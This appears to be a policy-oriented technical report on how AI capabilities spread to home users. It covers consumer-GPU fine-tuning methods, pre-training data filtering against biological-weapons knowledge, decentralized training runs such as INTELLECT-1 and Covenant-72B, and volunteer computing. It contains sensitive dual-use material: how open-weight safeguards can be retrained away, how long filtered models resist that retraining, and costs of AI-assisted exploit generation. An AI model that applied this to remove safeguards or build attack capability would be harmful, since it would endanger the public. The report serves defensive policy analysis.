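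None of this progress happened on home computers. Epoch AI puts the training of gpt-oss-20b, the OpenAI model that fits on a 16-gigabyte card, at 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. An RTX 5090 running nonstop at full speed would need 83 years for that much computation. GPT-5 took about 120 times as much, by Epoch AI's rough estimate. The lag therefore measures how quickly companies with data centres pass capabilities on to people at home, and does not show that home hardware can produce new ones.

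### Diffusion and the time to adapt

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown gave a general account of this spread in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls. More people and organisations can then afford to reach that level, which the paper calls the access effect. Everyone also gets better results from the same budget, which it calls the performance effect. The leading developers, who have the largest budgets, can therefore stay ahead and discover new capabilities first, even as their older ones spread.

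Their account concerns training, and on its own it would imply a much longer lag for home users. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would need about two and a half years to match the leader's current model. Someone with a single gaming card has far less than a hundredth. The measured lag is under a year because home users don't have to train the small model themselves; a company with thousands of chips trains it and gives away the weights.

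Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest developers should test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, since they will usually encounter such capabilities first. Governments can use this warning to prepare defences or, for the most dangerous capabilities, to intervene in their spread.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, centers her essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) on this waiting time, which she calls an adaptation buffer. The buffer runs from when a capability first appears at the frontier to when it is widely available. Toner thinks that trying to stop capabilities from spreading at all would fail or require very intrusive controls. She would rather assume they will spread and use the buffer to make society more resilient.

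AISI likewise treats the cybersecurity lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. That time may be short. In 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI models with advanced hacking abilities were only months from being publicly available, according to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*.

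Fixing a weakness also takes longer than finding it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A few months may be enough to write a fix but not to install it on every computer that needs it.

As long as anyone can rent data-centre hardware, the buffer ends as soon as a capable open-weight model of any size is released. AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated network attack, using up to 100 million tokens, costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The single-card lag matters little to an attacker who can pay these prices. It would matter more if governments closed or monitored data centres, because most people could then run only the models that fit on their own hardware.

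A government could also lengthen the buffer by controlling how small models are made, because they are trained in the same data centres as large ones. A limit on only the largest training runs would delay new frontier capabilities but would not lengthen the buffer, because developers could still compress existing capabilities into models for a gaming card.

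## Fine-tuning a model at home

People at home depend on companies for new small models, but they can change a model once they have its weights. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as solved mathematics problems or a firm's past emails. Memory limits fine-tuning on a gaming card more than speed does. At full speed, an RTX 5090 could fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens in about 40 minutes.

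### Why training needs more memory than inference

In training, the software runs an example through the model, measures the error in its predictions and works backwards through the layers to calculate gradients. A weight's gradient shows how the error would change if that weight increased slightly. An optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust the weights. The usual optimizer, Adam, sets the size of each adjustment from two running averages it keeps for each weight, one of the gradient and one of the gradient's square. The software also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, because many adjustments are so small that rounding to 16 bits would erase them.

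*An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (Yang and Wen, 2026) adds up the parts. The last column shows their calculation for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| | Bytes per parameter | 8-billion-parameter model (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 16 |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 16 |
| Precise copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 32 |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 | 64 |
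| Total | 16 | 128 |

Fully fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model takes 112 gigabytes of memory, plus space for each layer's intermediate results, which the software must store until it has calculated the gradients. Recomputing these results when needed saves more than 80% of that extra space but adds about 30% to the computation. Inference at 16 bits needs only the model's weights, which take up 14 gigabytes.

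Much of this data can stay in the PC's main memory. Offloading slows training much less than it slows text generation, because in training each layer processes thousands of tokens every time it is copied to the card. Yang and Wen's program loads one layer at a time onto the card, while the main processor updates layers the card has finished with. On a PC with an RTX 4090 and 256 gigabytes of main memory, it fine-tuned models of up to 24 billion parameters at over 95% of the card's peak performance. Using solid-state disks as well raised the limit to 90 billion, at a lower speed.

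Other programs need less main memory. *LLMQ* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on a 16-gigabyte card with 54 gigabytes of main memory. *ChunkFT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the memory needed on the card to 13.7 gigabytes for a model of that size by working on a changing subset of the weights.

### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of the extra memory by freezing the original weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed learning a small correction to each weight matrix instead:

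W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

W is the frozen matrix, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product is the same size as W. The rank, r, is a small number such as 16, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

A square matrix with 4,096 rows contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, LoRA's two smaller matrices, B and A, together contain 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many as the full matrix. At 16 bytes per trained weight, training the full matrix takes 268 megabytes of memory. LoRA takes 36 megabytes, of which 34 hold the frozen weights and two are for training B and A.

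Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The correction to the model took up 35 megabytes. People can therefore share a fine-tuned model as a small file that others add to their own copy of the original, as users of image generators commonly do.

### What fits on a gaming card

LoRA still has to hold the frozen model in memory. *FinLoRA* (2024) measured 31 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, nearly all the memory of an RTX 5090. With the frozen weights at 4 bits, the same job took 8.3 gigabytes.

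*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced the 4-bit version. Ordinary fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model took more than 780 gigabytes of memory, and QLoRA made it possible on one 48-gigabyte professional card. It quantizes the frozen weights to 4 bits and passes the error signal back through them, but adjusts only the LoRA matrices, which stay at 16 bits. The sixteen possible 4-bit values are spaced to match the bell-shaped distribution of typical weights. QLoRA also quantizes the scales, which saved about three gigabytes on the largest model, and moves the optimizer's data into main memory when a long text causes a spike in memory use.

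"QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" (2023) fine-tuned a 33-billion-parameter model on a 24-gigabyte consumer card in under 12 hours. Since then, the main advances for home users have been better models of that size and new ways to train all of a model's weights.

| Method | Parameters | 24 GB card | 32 GB card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, standard software | 8 billion | no | no |
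| Full fine-tuning, ChunkFT | 7–8 billion | yes | yes |
| Full fine-tuning, Yang and Wen | 24 billion | with 256 GB of main memory | with 256 GB of main memory |
| LoRA, 16-bit weights | 8 billion | no | barely |
| QLoRA | 33 billion | yes | yes |
| QLoRA | 70 billion | no (needs 43 GB) | no |

Qwen3.8 27B should fit on either card with QLoRA. Its 4-bit layers and two 16-bit token tables would take up about 18 gigabytes, leaving 6 gigabytes on the smaller card and 14 on the larger for everything else. People often fine-tune models well below this size. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) reports using LoRA to train models of up to 4 billion parameters on one RTX 4090 and of 8 billion on two.

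### When a small correction is enough

The most thorough comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning is *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by Thinking Machines, an AI company that promotes fine-tuning. LoRA learned just as well from small and medium-sized datasets with about two-thirds of the computation, but it needed a learning rate ten times as high and corrections in every layer. Hu and colleagues had corrected only the attention layers, and many later users copied them, which may explain some of LoRA's weaker results elsewhere.

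LoRA fell behind when the dataset contained more information than the correction could store. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that neural networks store about two bits per parameter, and estimates that typical text contains about one bit of information per token. A rank-16 correction to an 8-billion-parameter model has about 44 million parameters, so it could memorise about 90 million tokens. That is plenty for a collection of example conversations but far less than the trillions of tokens used in pre-training.

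Older results are less favourable. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model where LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning. Rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on instruction following, but not on continued pre-training. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, so similar test scores do not mean the models are equivalent.

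### Reinforcement learning on one card

Companies use reinforcement learning to improve their models' reasoning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely. Because the program checks only whether an answer is right, each answer provides about one bit of information. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which provided about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 correction has 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that much information, and it matched full fine-tuning.

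The memory problem is worse here because the software has to generate answers as well as learn from them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that a card with room for the model's weights may still not have enough memory for the whole run. It puts the memory needed to fully fine-tune a model with just 1.7 billion parameters at around 50 gigabytes.

Chung and Du (2026), in *PocketRL*, trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model on one RTX 5090. They reduced the memory needed for the weights and optimizer from 113 to 18 gibibytes (a gibibyte is 7% larger than a gigabyte). The software uses one set of 16-bit weights for both generating answers and training. Instead of also keeping a 32-bit copy, it stores a 4-bit remainder for each weight, which carries the rounding error into the next adjustment.

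The optimizer's data shrinks even more. A layer's gradient depends on the layer's inputs, which vary mostly along a few directions. The software finds 128 such directions and stores the gradient only along those. In a smaller model this preserved 45% of the gradient, by squared size, compared with 7% for random directions. The software regularly chooses new directions, so the total change to the weights is not confined to a low rank, unlike in LoRA. An AI agent devised these methods after Chung and Du gave it the goal of training a 7-billion-parameter model on one card.

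Training took 7.3 hours, which would cost $4.71 on a rented card or about 60 cents in electricity at home. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 13.4% to 43.0%, slightly above the 42.1% average of other groups' models built from the same base. The cheapest of those models cost an estimated $54 to train. Chung and Du needed four RTX 5090s and about nine hours to train Qwen3.8 27B, whose average rose from 47.9% to 64.7%.

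The models probably learned less than their gains suggest. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 30% on one of the tests when it chose tokens partly at random, as in the main comparison, but 50% when it always chose the most likely token. Much of the improvement to 80% may therefore have come from making the model more consistent. Thinking Machines avoided this family of models in some experiments because they had been pre-trained on data that improved their mathematics. The larger model was limited to 3,000 tokens per answer in training, far fewer than it often uses, so part of what it learned may have been to finish sooner.

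### Narrow skills and general ability

Fine-tuning at home works best for changing how a model uses the knowledge it already has. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends LoRA for a new style or format and full fine-tuning for deep changes in knowledge. Changing a model's style also takes little data. Dettmers and colleagues made a better chatbot with 9,000 example conversations than with a sample from a much larger general collection. Their best model reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a test that GPT-4 graded. But they warned that such tests were unreliable and that a high score did not imply strong results on tests of knowledge.

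Raising a model's general ability takes much more computation, and pre-training even a small model on one card would take years. Reinforcement learning needs less data, but computation soon limits it too. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, on 5.3 million answers, and Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce the result. At the speed Chung and Du measured, one card would need 38 days to process that many short answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. R1-Zero had 671 billion parameters, and its answers were often much longer.

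A single graphics card can therefore produce a specialized model but is unlikely to produce one that is better at everything. A specialized model may be enough for some dangerous uses.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of open models

People with a model's open weights can also train away the safeguards its developer added. One response is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

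The filter first flagged every document that contained at least two terms associated with biological threats, about 8% of the pre-training documents. The stronger version removed all the flagged documents. A milder version, used for the final part of training, had a second model read them and restore the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

The filtered models scored about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. In one question format they scored no better than chance. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards that developers add after pre-training can withstand.

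O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens of retraining is not very much, and that anyone able to do a little retraining can probably afford to do more. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, since even the relatively harmless test material cost its creators over $200,000. Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. No defence they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. Filtering also does not seem to work well against tendencies such as abusive language, which require no precise knowledge. The models were weak for their size, and multiple-choice questions are a limited measure of what someone could do with a model's help.

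Later work suggests that filtering could become stronger. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. The largest model filtered this way, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better as models grew, and the filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions.

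*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined document filtering with occasional training steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The billion-parameter model had to train on 2.1 million tokens of medical articles to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. Both numbers are far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps because a model can learn the style of medical articles much faster than the facts in them.

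Some developers already filter the training data for open models in biology. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. For general-purpose models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Filtering would probably be hard to apply to hacking, which draws on much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

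Filtering is a form of selective slowing that requires no control over gaming cards, because developers do it in the data centre before they release a model. However, it does not affect models that people have already downloaded, and if one developer released a capable model without filtering, that model would be available to everyone.

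## Training one model across the internet: INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

People who fine-tune a model at home still depend on the company that pre-trained it in a data centre. To do without the company, they would need decentralized training, in which machines in many places train one model together and exchange results over ordinary internet connections. Developers have trained several language models this way since 2024.

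### The obstacle

The standard way to train on many machines is data parallelism. Each machine holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The machines then average their gradients and apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical. They have to exchange gradients after every batch, and each set of gradients contains as many numbers as the model has parameters.

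Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long this would take for a model like DeepSeek V3 at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and needed about 235,000 adjustments. At 32 bits per number, sending one set of gradients and receiving the average means moving 43 trillion bits, which would take eight days. All 235,000 exchanges would take about 5,000 years. For each exchange to finish within ten minutes, the model could have only about 600 million parameters.

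### Exchanging updates less often

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let groups of machines train separately for hundreds of steps before they share anything. All the machines in a group are in one place, with fast links between them. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, repeats this cycle:

1. Every group starts from the same weights and has its own share of the training data.
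2. Each group trains its copy for a set number of steps, such as 500, with an ordinary optimizer.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference is its update.
4. The groups average their updates, and a second optimizer applies the average to the shared weights. This optimizer has momentum, so it also carries over part of the earlier updates.
5. Every group replaces its copy with the new shared weights.

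Exchanging once every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to about ten. The loss in quality can be very small. Eight groups that trained a 150-million-parameter model this way reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data-parallel training with the same data and computation. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%.

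Adding more copies is a bigger problem, because each copy drifts in its own direction between exchanges. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce, in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. The table shows the change in loss compared with data-parallel training on the same amount of data.

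| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

These small percentages matter because loss falls very slowly as computation increases. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had this effect, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times the computation of a centralized run to get the same result.

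That is a long way to extrapolate from eight copies. The result may be too pessimistic for large models, since the penalty shrinks as models grow. But when Douillard's team went from 8 groups to 64, using eight times as much data and computation, perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96.

### Making each update smaller

Quantization works for updates as well as for weights. Using 4 bits per number instead of 32 makes an update one-eighth the size, which would shorten the ten years of exchanges to about 16 months. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) found no sign of lower quality at 4 bits, even in billion-parameter models. The machines round only what they send, and use 32 bits to add up the updates they receive. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) argues that updates tolerate rounding better than weights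 do because an update contains only the changes since the last exchange.

Another way to shrink an update is to send only the largest changes. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo, which divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends the 64 largest from each. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction.

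Each machine stores the other 98% of the changes, reduces them by 5% and adds them to its next update. This method, called error feedback, preserves small changes that repeat in the same direction. Suppose a weight should change by 0.2 in every round, but the machine sends only changes above 0.5. The total grows from 0.2 to 0.39 and then to 0.57, so the machine sends it in the third round.

The change arrives late, after the other weights have shifted. Lidin and colleagues nevertheless describe SparseLoCo as more accurate than methods that send complete updates. Epoch AI expects compression to reduce quality moderately and notes that developers have not yet tested many of these techniques at scale or in combination.

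### Sending while computing

In the original DiLoCo, the chips sit idle during every exchange. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into groups of layers and exchanges one group at a time, which lowers the peak load on the connection. Each machine keeps training while the data is in transit. When the new shared weights arrive a few steps later, the machine blends them with its own, which have changed in the meantime.

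Together with 4-bit updates and infrequent exchanges, this reduced the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100. In a simulation of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, connections of 1 to 5 gigabits per second were enough to keep chips computing 95% of the time, while data-parallel training needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second. But even one gigabit per second is 17 times the home upload speed in Epoch AI's example.

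Overlapping also makes training less stable, because the weights that arrive are out of date. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) notes that quality falls if the delay is longer than about five steps. In its test of overlapping on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was not divided into parts, training broke down within about 900 steps. The paper suggests that the full method may stay stable because it exchanges one part at a time.

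### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralized training, trained INTELLECT-1 between 10 October and 22 November 2024. The model has 10 billion parameters, and training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Thirty companies and individuals contributed servers with eight H100s each. At most 14 servers (112 chips) were used at once, in up to eight data centres on three continents.

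The servers trained separately for 100 steps, which took 38 minutes, and then exchanged 8-bit updates. Compared with exchanging 32-bit gradients after every step, this cut the data sent by a factor of 400. The time lost depended on distance:

| Location of the servers | Median time per exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
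| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

The connections between servers carried 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second, far more than most homes can upload. They sometimes slowed down for no apparent reason, so the software kept measuring them and changed the order in which the servers passed on data. The software handled single servers joining or leaving well, but when four out of twelve dropped out at once, Prime Intellect went back to a saved copy of the model. With all 112 chips working continuously, the run could have finished in about two and a half weeks, but it started with only four servers.

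INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, released in early 2023 and trained on as many tokens as INTELLECT-1, scored 35.1% and 46.9%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, INTELLECT-1 scored 72% and LLaMA-7B scored 78%. The models' training data differed, so these scores don't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time that took a similar amount of computation to train. This suggests that decentralization reduced quality only slightly.

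### Covenant-72B

In March 2026, Covenant AI released Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Training it on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) calls Covenant-72B's training the largest decentralized pre-training run completed by then.

Prime Intellect approved each participant in INTELLECT-1, but anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant's run. Participants worked through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing to AI projects. At least 70 took part over the run. An average of 17 contributed to each round, with a maximum of 20.

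Anyone could join and might cheat, so the software tested whether updates from a sample of participants improved the model's predictions. It also compared how much an update helped on the data assigned to that participant and on other data. A participant who copied someone else's update would probably do better on the other data, and would receive a negative score. The software scaled each update by its size so that no single participant could dominate the average.

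The participants trained for 30 steps in 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds on the exchange, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1's global exchanges took about eight minutes, even though its model was one-seventh the size.

Lidin and colleagues give maximum connection speeds of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which some homes have. These speeds are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. Each compressed update was about 2 gigabytes, so uploading one would take 143 seconds and downloading the other 19 updates would take ten minutes. The limits may have applied separately to each of a server's eight chips.

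The table compares Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in data centres: K2, from the open-source project LLM360, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. ARC-Challenge tests school science, and WinoGrande tests common sense.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Approximate FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
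| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

After further training as chatbots, the models differed more. Covenant's chatbot scored 64% on school mathematics problems, compared with 79% for K2's, but it led 26% to 19% on harder competition problems. Differences in data and training methods could explain much of these gaps. Overall, training over the internet produced a model about as good as one trained centrally with a similar amount of computation.

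Both comparison models were old by 2026, and LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. Other decentralized runs have gone worse. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous Research trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, scored 24% on MMLU in Lidin and colleagues' tests, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

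### Whose machines took part

Participants in both runs supplied data-centre servers, not gaming PCs. People without their own servers can rent them by the hour. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that a server meeting Covenant's minimum, eight NVIDIA B200 chips, rents for about $50 an hour. Cruz, who works on a competing method, concludes that almost no one can join such a run, even though it is formally open to all.

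Under the paper's settings, each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, so 17 participants would need about 5,500 rounds, or 80 days without interruptions. At $50 an hour each, their servers would cost about $1.6 million for the whole run.

Gaming PCs are unsuitable mainly because every participant has to hold a complete copy of the model. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training a 72-billion-parameter model takes 1,152 gigabytes of memory, as much as 36 RTX 5090s have combined. One RTX 5090 running at 40% of its peak speed would also need about 17 hours for the work that each participant did in 20 minutes. Some volunteer projects avoid the memory limit by splitting the model so that each home graphics card holds only a few layers.

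### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Most of the work in reinforcement learning is writing answers to problems, which machines can do without exchanging data with one another. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used this to improve QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba. Contributors' machines downloaded the current weights and wrote answers to mathematics and programming problems. For each round, a central cluster run by Prime Intellect collected 4,096 answers, adjusted the weights and sent out the new version.

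Even at 10,000 tokens each, 4,096 answers come to less than 200 megabytes of text, compared with 62 gigabytes for the model's weights. Sending the weights to all contributors took an average of 14 minutes but caused almost no waiting. While the central cluster spent about 22 minutes on each round, contributors could keep writing answers with a version two rounds old, because a correct answer from a slightly outdated model is still useful for training.

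Contributors also need much less memory than in pre-training, because they only run the model. Contributors did about 4.5 times as much computation as the central cluster. Jaghouar and colleagues expect this ratio to rise as problems get harder, because a model then needs more attempts for each success.

A contributor could cheat by using a smaller model or returning made-up answers. To prevent this, the software attached a compact record of the model's internal calculations to each answer, and a trusted machine recalculated some of these records. Checking an answer can be up to 100 times as fast as writing it, because the checker can process all the answer's tokens at once.

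Jaghouar and colleagues say that consumer cards can do this kind of work, but a typical gaming PC could not have joined easily. At 16 bits, the weights alone would fill two RTX 5090s. A quantized version would fit on one, but the check is designed to reject answers from quantized models. At 100 megabits per second, each new version would take 83 minutes to download, and the central cluster would finish almost four more rounds in that time.

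The gains were small. Scores rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 66.1% to 67.8% on programming problems, but fell from 83.4% to 81.5% on following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the modest improvement to the extensive reinforcement learning that Alibaba had already done. INTELLECT-2 is therefore better evidence that the method works over the internet than that it greatly improves models. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting, according to Epoch AI.

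### How fast decentralized training is growing

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the computation used in decentralized training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold a year recently for frontier training. The largest decentralized runs were still about a thousand times smaller than the largest frontier runs. Epoch AI calculated that decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued.

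Epoch AI doubts that they will, but not because of slow connections. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the remedies, infrequent exchanges and 8-bit updates. Epoch AI estimates that smaller updates would allow a run with 64 times as much computation over the same connections, and that overlapping would multiply that by four, to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is close to the estimate for GPT-4.

Assembling enough chips is the harder problem. Based on earlier volunteer and cryptocurrency networks, Epoch AI thinks decentralized training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but it does not expect their runs to reach the scale of frontier runs this decade. The gap between decentralized and frontier runs matters for regulation because many proposals assume governments can find large training runs by watching data centres.

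The runs of 2026 have fallen behind the trend of 20-fold growth a year. Covenant-72B came out about 16 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much computation. That is growth of about fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier. At 20-fold a year, it would have used about 50 times as much. The later runs with published figures were smaller. The table includes a conventional run for comparison, and its computation figures are estimates based on the number of active parameters and tokens.

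| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B, March | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 participants with at least eight B200s each |
| Orion-100B, mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 rented A100s |
| Pluralis-8B, July | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer cards |
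| Marin, September to December (conventional) | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Donated GPUs |

The figures for Pluralis-8B, the exception to the use of data-centre servers, come from Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*.

Parameter counts are a poor measure of these runs. Orion-100B has 100 billion parameters, which its developers split into 16 parts. They ran three copies of each part, each on a single data-centre chip, and training was about 65% as fast as it would have been with all the chips in one place. But they stopped after two days to save money. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, or two trillion for a model of this size. Training on that many would take seven years at Orion's 9,000 tokens per second.

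Other announcements of large models need the same caution. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that another Bittensor project demonstrated that it could train a 176-billion-parameter model on four internet-connected machines, but this gives little indication of how long a complete run would take. BlockEden.xyz describes plans for a trillion-parameter run on the part of Bittensor where Covenant-72B was made, following a governance crisis there. A later model from the same part of the network, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has 10 billion parameters.

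The conventional run in the table is also far from the frontier. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced it in September, with pre-training due to finish on 1 December. The run was planned to use about five times as much computation as Covenant-72B. The foundation of Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and his wife Lori donated the computing power.

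The largest companies can use these methods too, as Kryś and colleagues noted. Google researchers developed both DiLoCo and its streaming version. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines how a company could link several giant data centres for a single training run when no one site can supply enough electricity. The company would own all the chips and could lay fast cables between the sites, so it would avoid most of the difficulties of training over the public internet.

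## Pooling home computers: Folding@home and Node0

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B used servers that few individuals could afford. But scientific projects have pooled large amounts of computing power from ordinary PCs, and a few AI developers hope to train models the same way.

### Folding@home in 2020

The Folding@home project asks volunteers to run protein simulations on their computers to help researchers understand diseases. It had about 30,000 volunteers in February 2020, when it turned to the coronavirus. According to IPS News, it had 400,000 in March and gained another 300,000 soon afterwards. Some of the new volunteers came from SETI@home, which had used volunteers' PCs to search for extraterrestrial radio signals and was closing down. *Folding@home's fight against COVID-19 enlists big tech, gamers, pro soccer* (Strait, 2020) reported more than 4 million participating computers by June.

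Epoch AI puts Folding@home's peak at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. About 2,500 H100s reach that speed in 16-bit operations. This comparison slightly understates Folding@home's capacity for AI, because the project counted full-precision operations and recent graphics cards are faster at the 16-bit operations used in AI. But Shilov (2020), in *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*, explains that the total included every device that had returned work in the previous 50 days, so the devices were not all running at once.

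The project struggled to use so many machines. It ran out of simulations to hand out. TechSpot's *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined* reported that about six terabytes of results arrived every hour, so staff had to spend their time making room on the servers.

*Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) describes the surge as temporary and the project's normal capacity as much lower. The 50-day count doesn't show how quickly people left, because volunteers stayed in the total for weeks after they stopped. Rosetta@home, a similar project, had about 55,000 active computers in September 2020. Later figures show about 23,000, with 86% less computing power.

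Folding@home gives a rough idea of how many people would lend their computers to a cause. It took a pandemic to attract 4 million machines, and even that many would equal only about 2% of the 190 million gaming cards in the middle estimate. Some of the machines contributed only their main processors.

### Why protein simulation splits and training does not

Simulating how even a small protein folds could take thousands of years on one computer. Folding@home's researchers found ways to split the problem into short simulations that run independently, as they explain in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*. A volunteer's computer downloads one simulation, runs it and returns the result. If the result never arrives, the project can give the same simulation to someone else.

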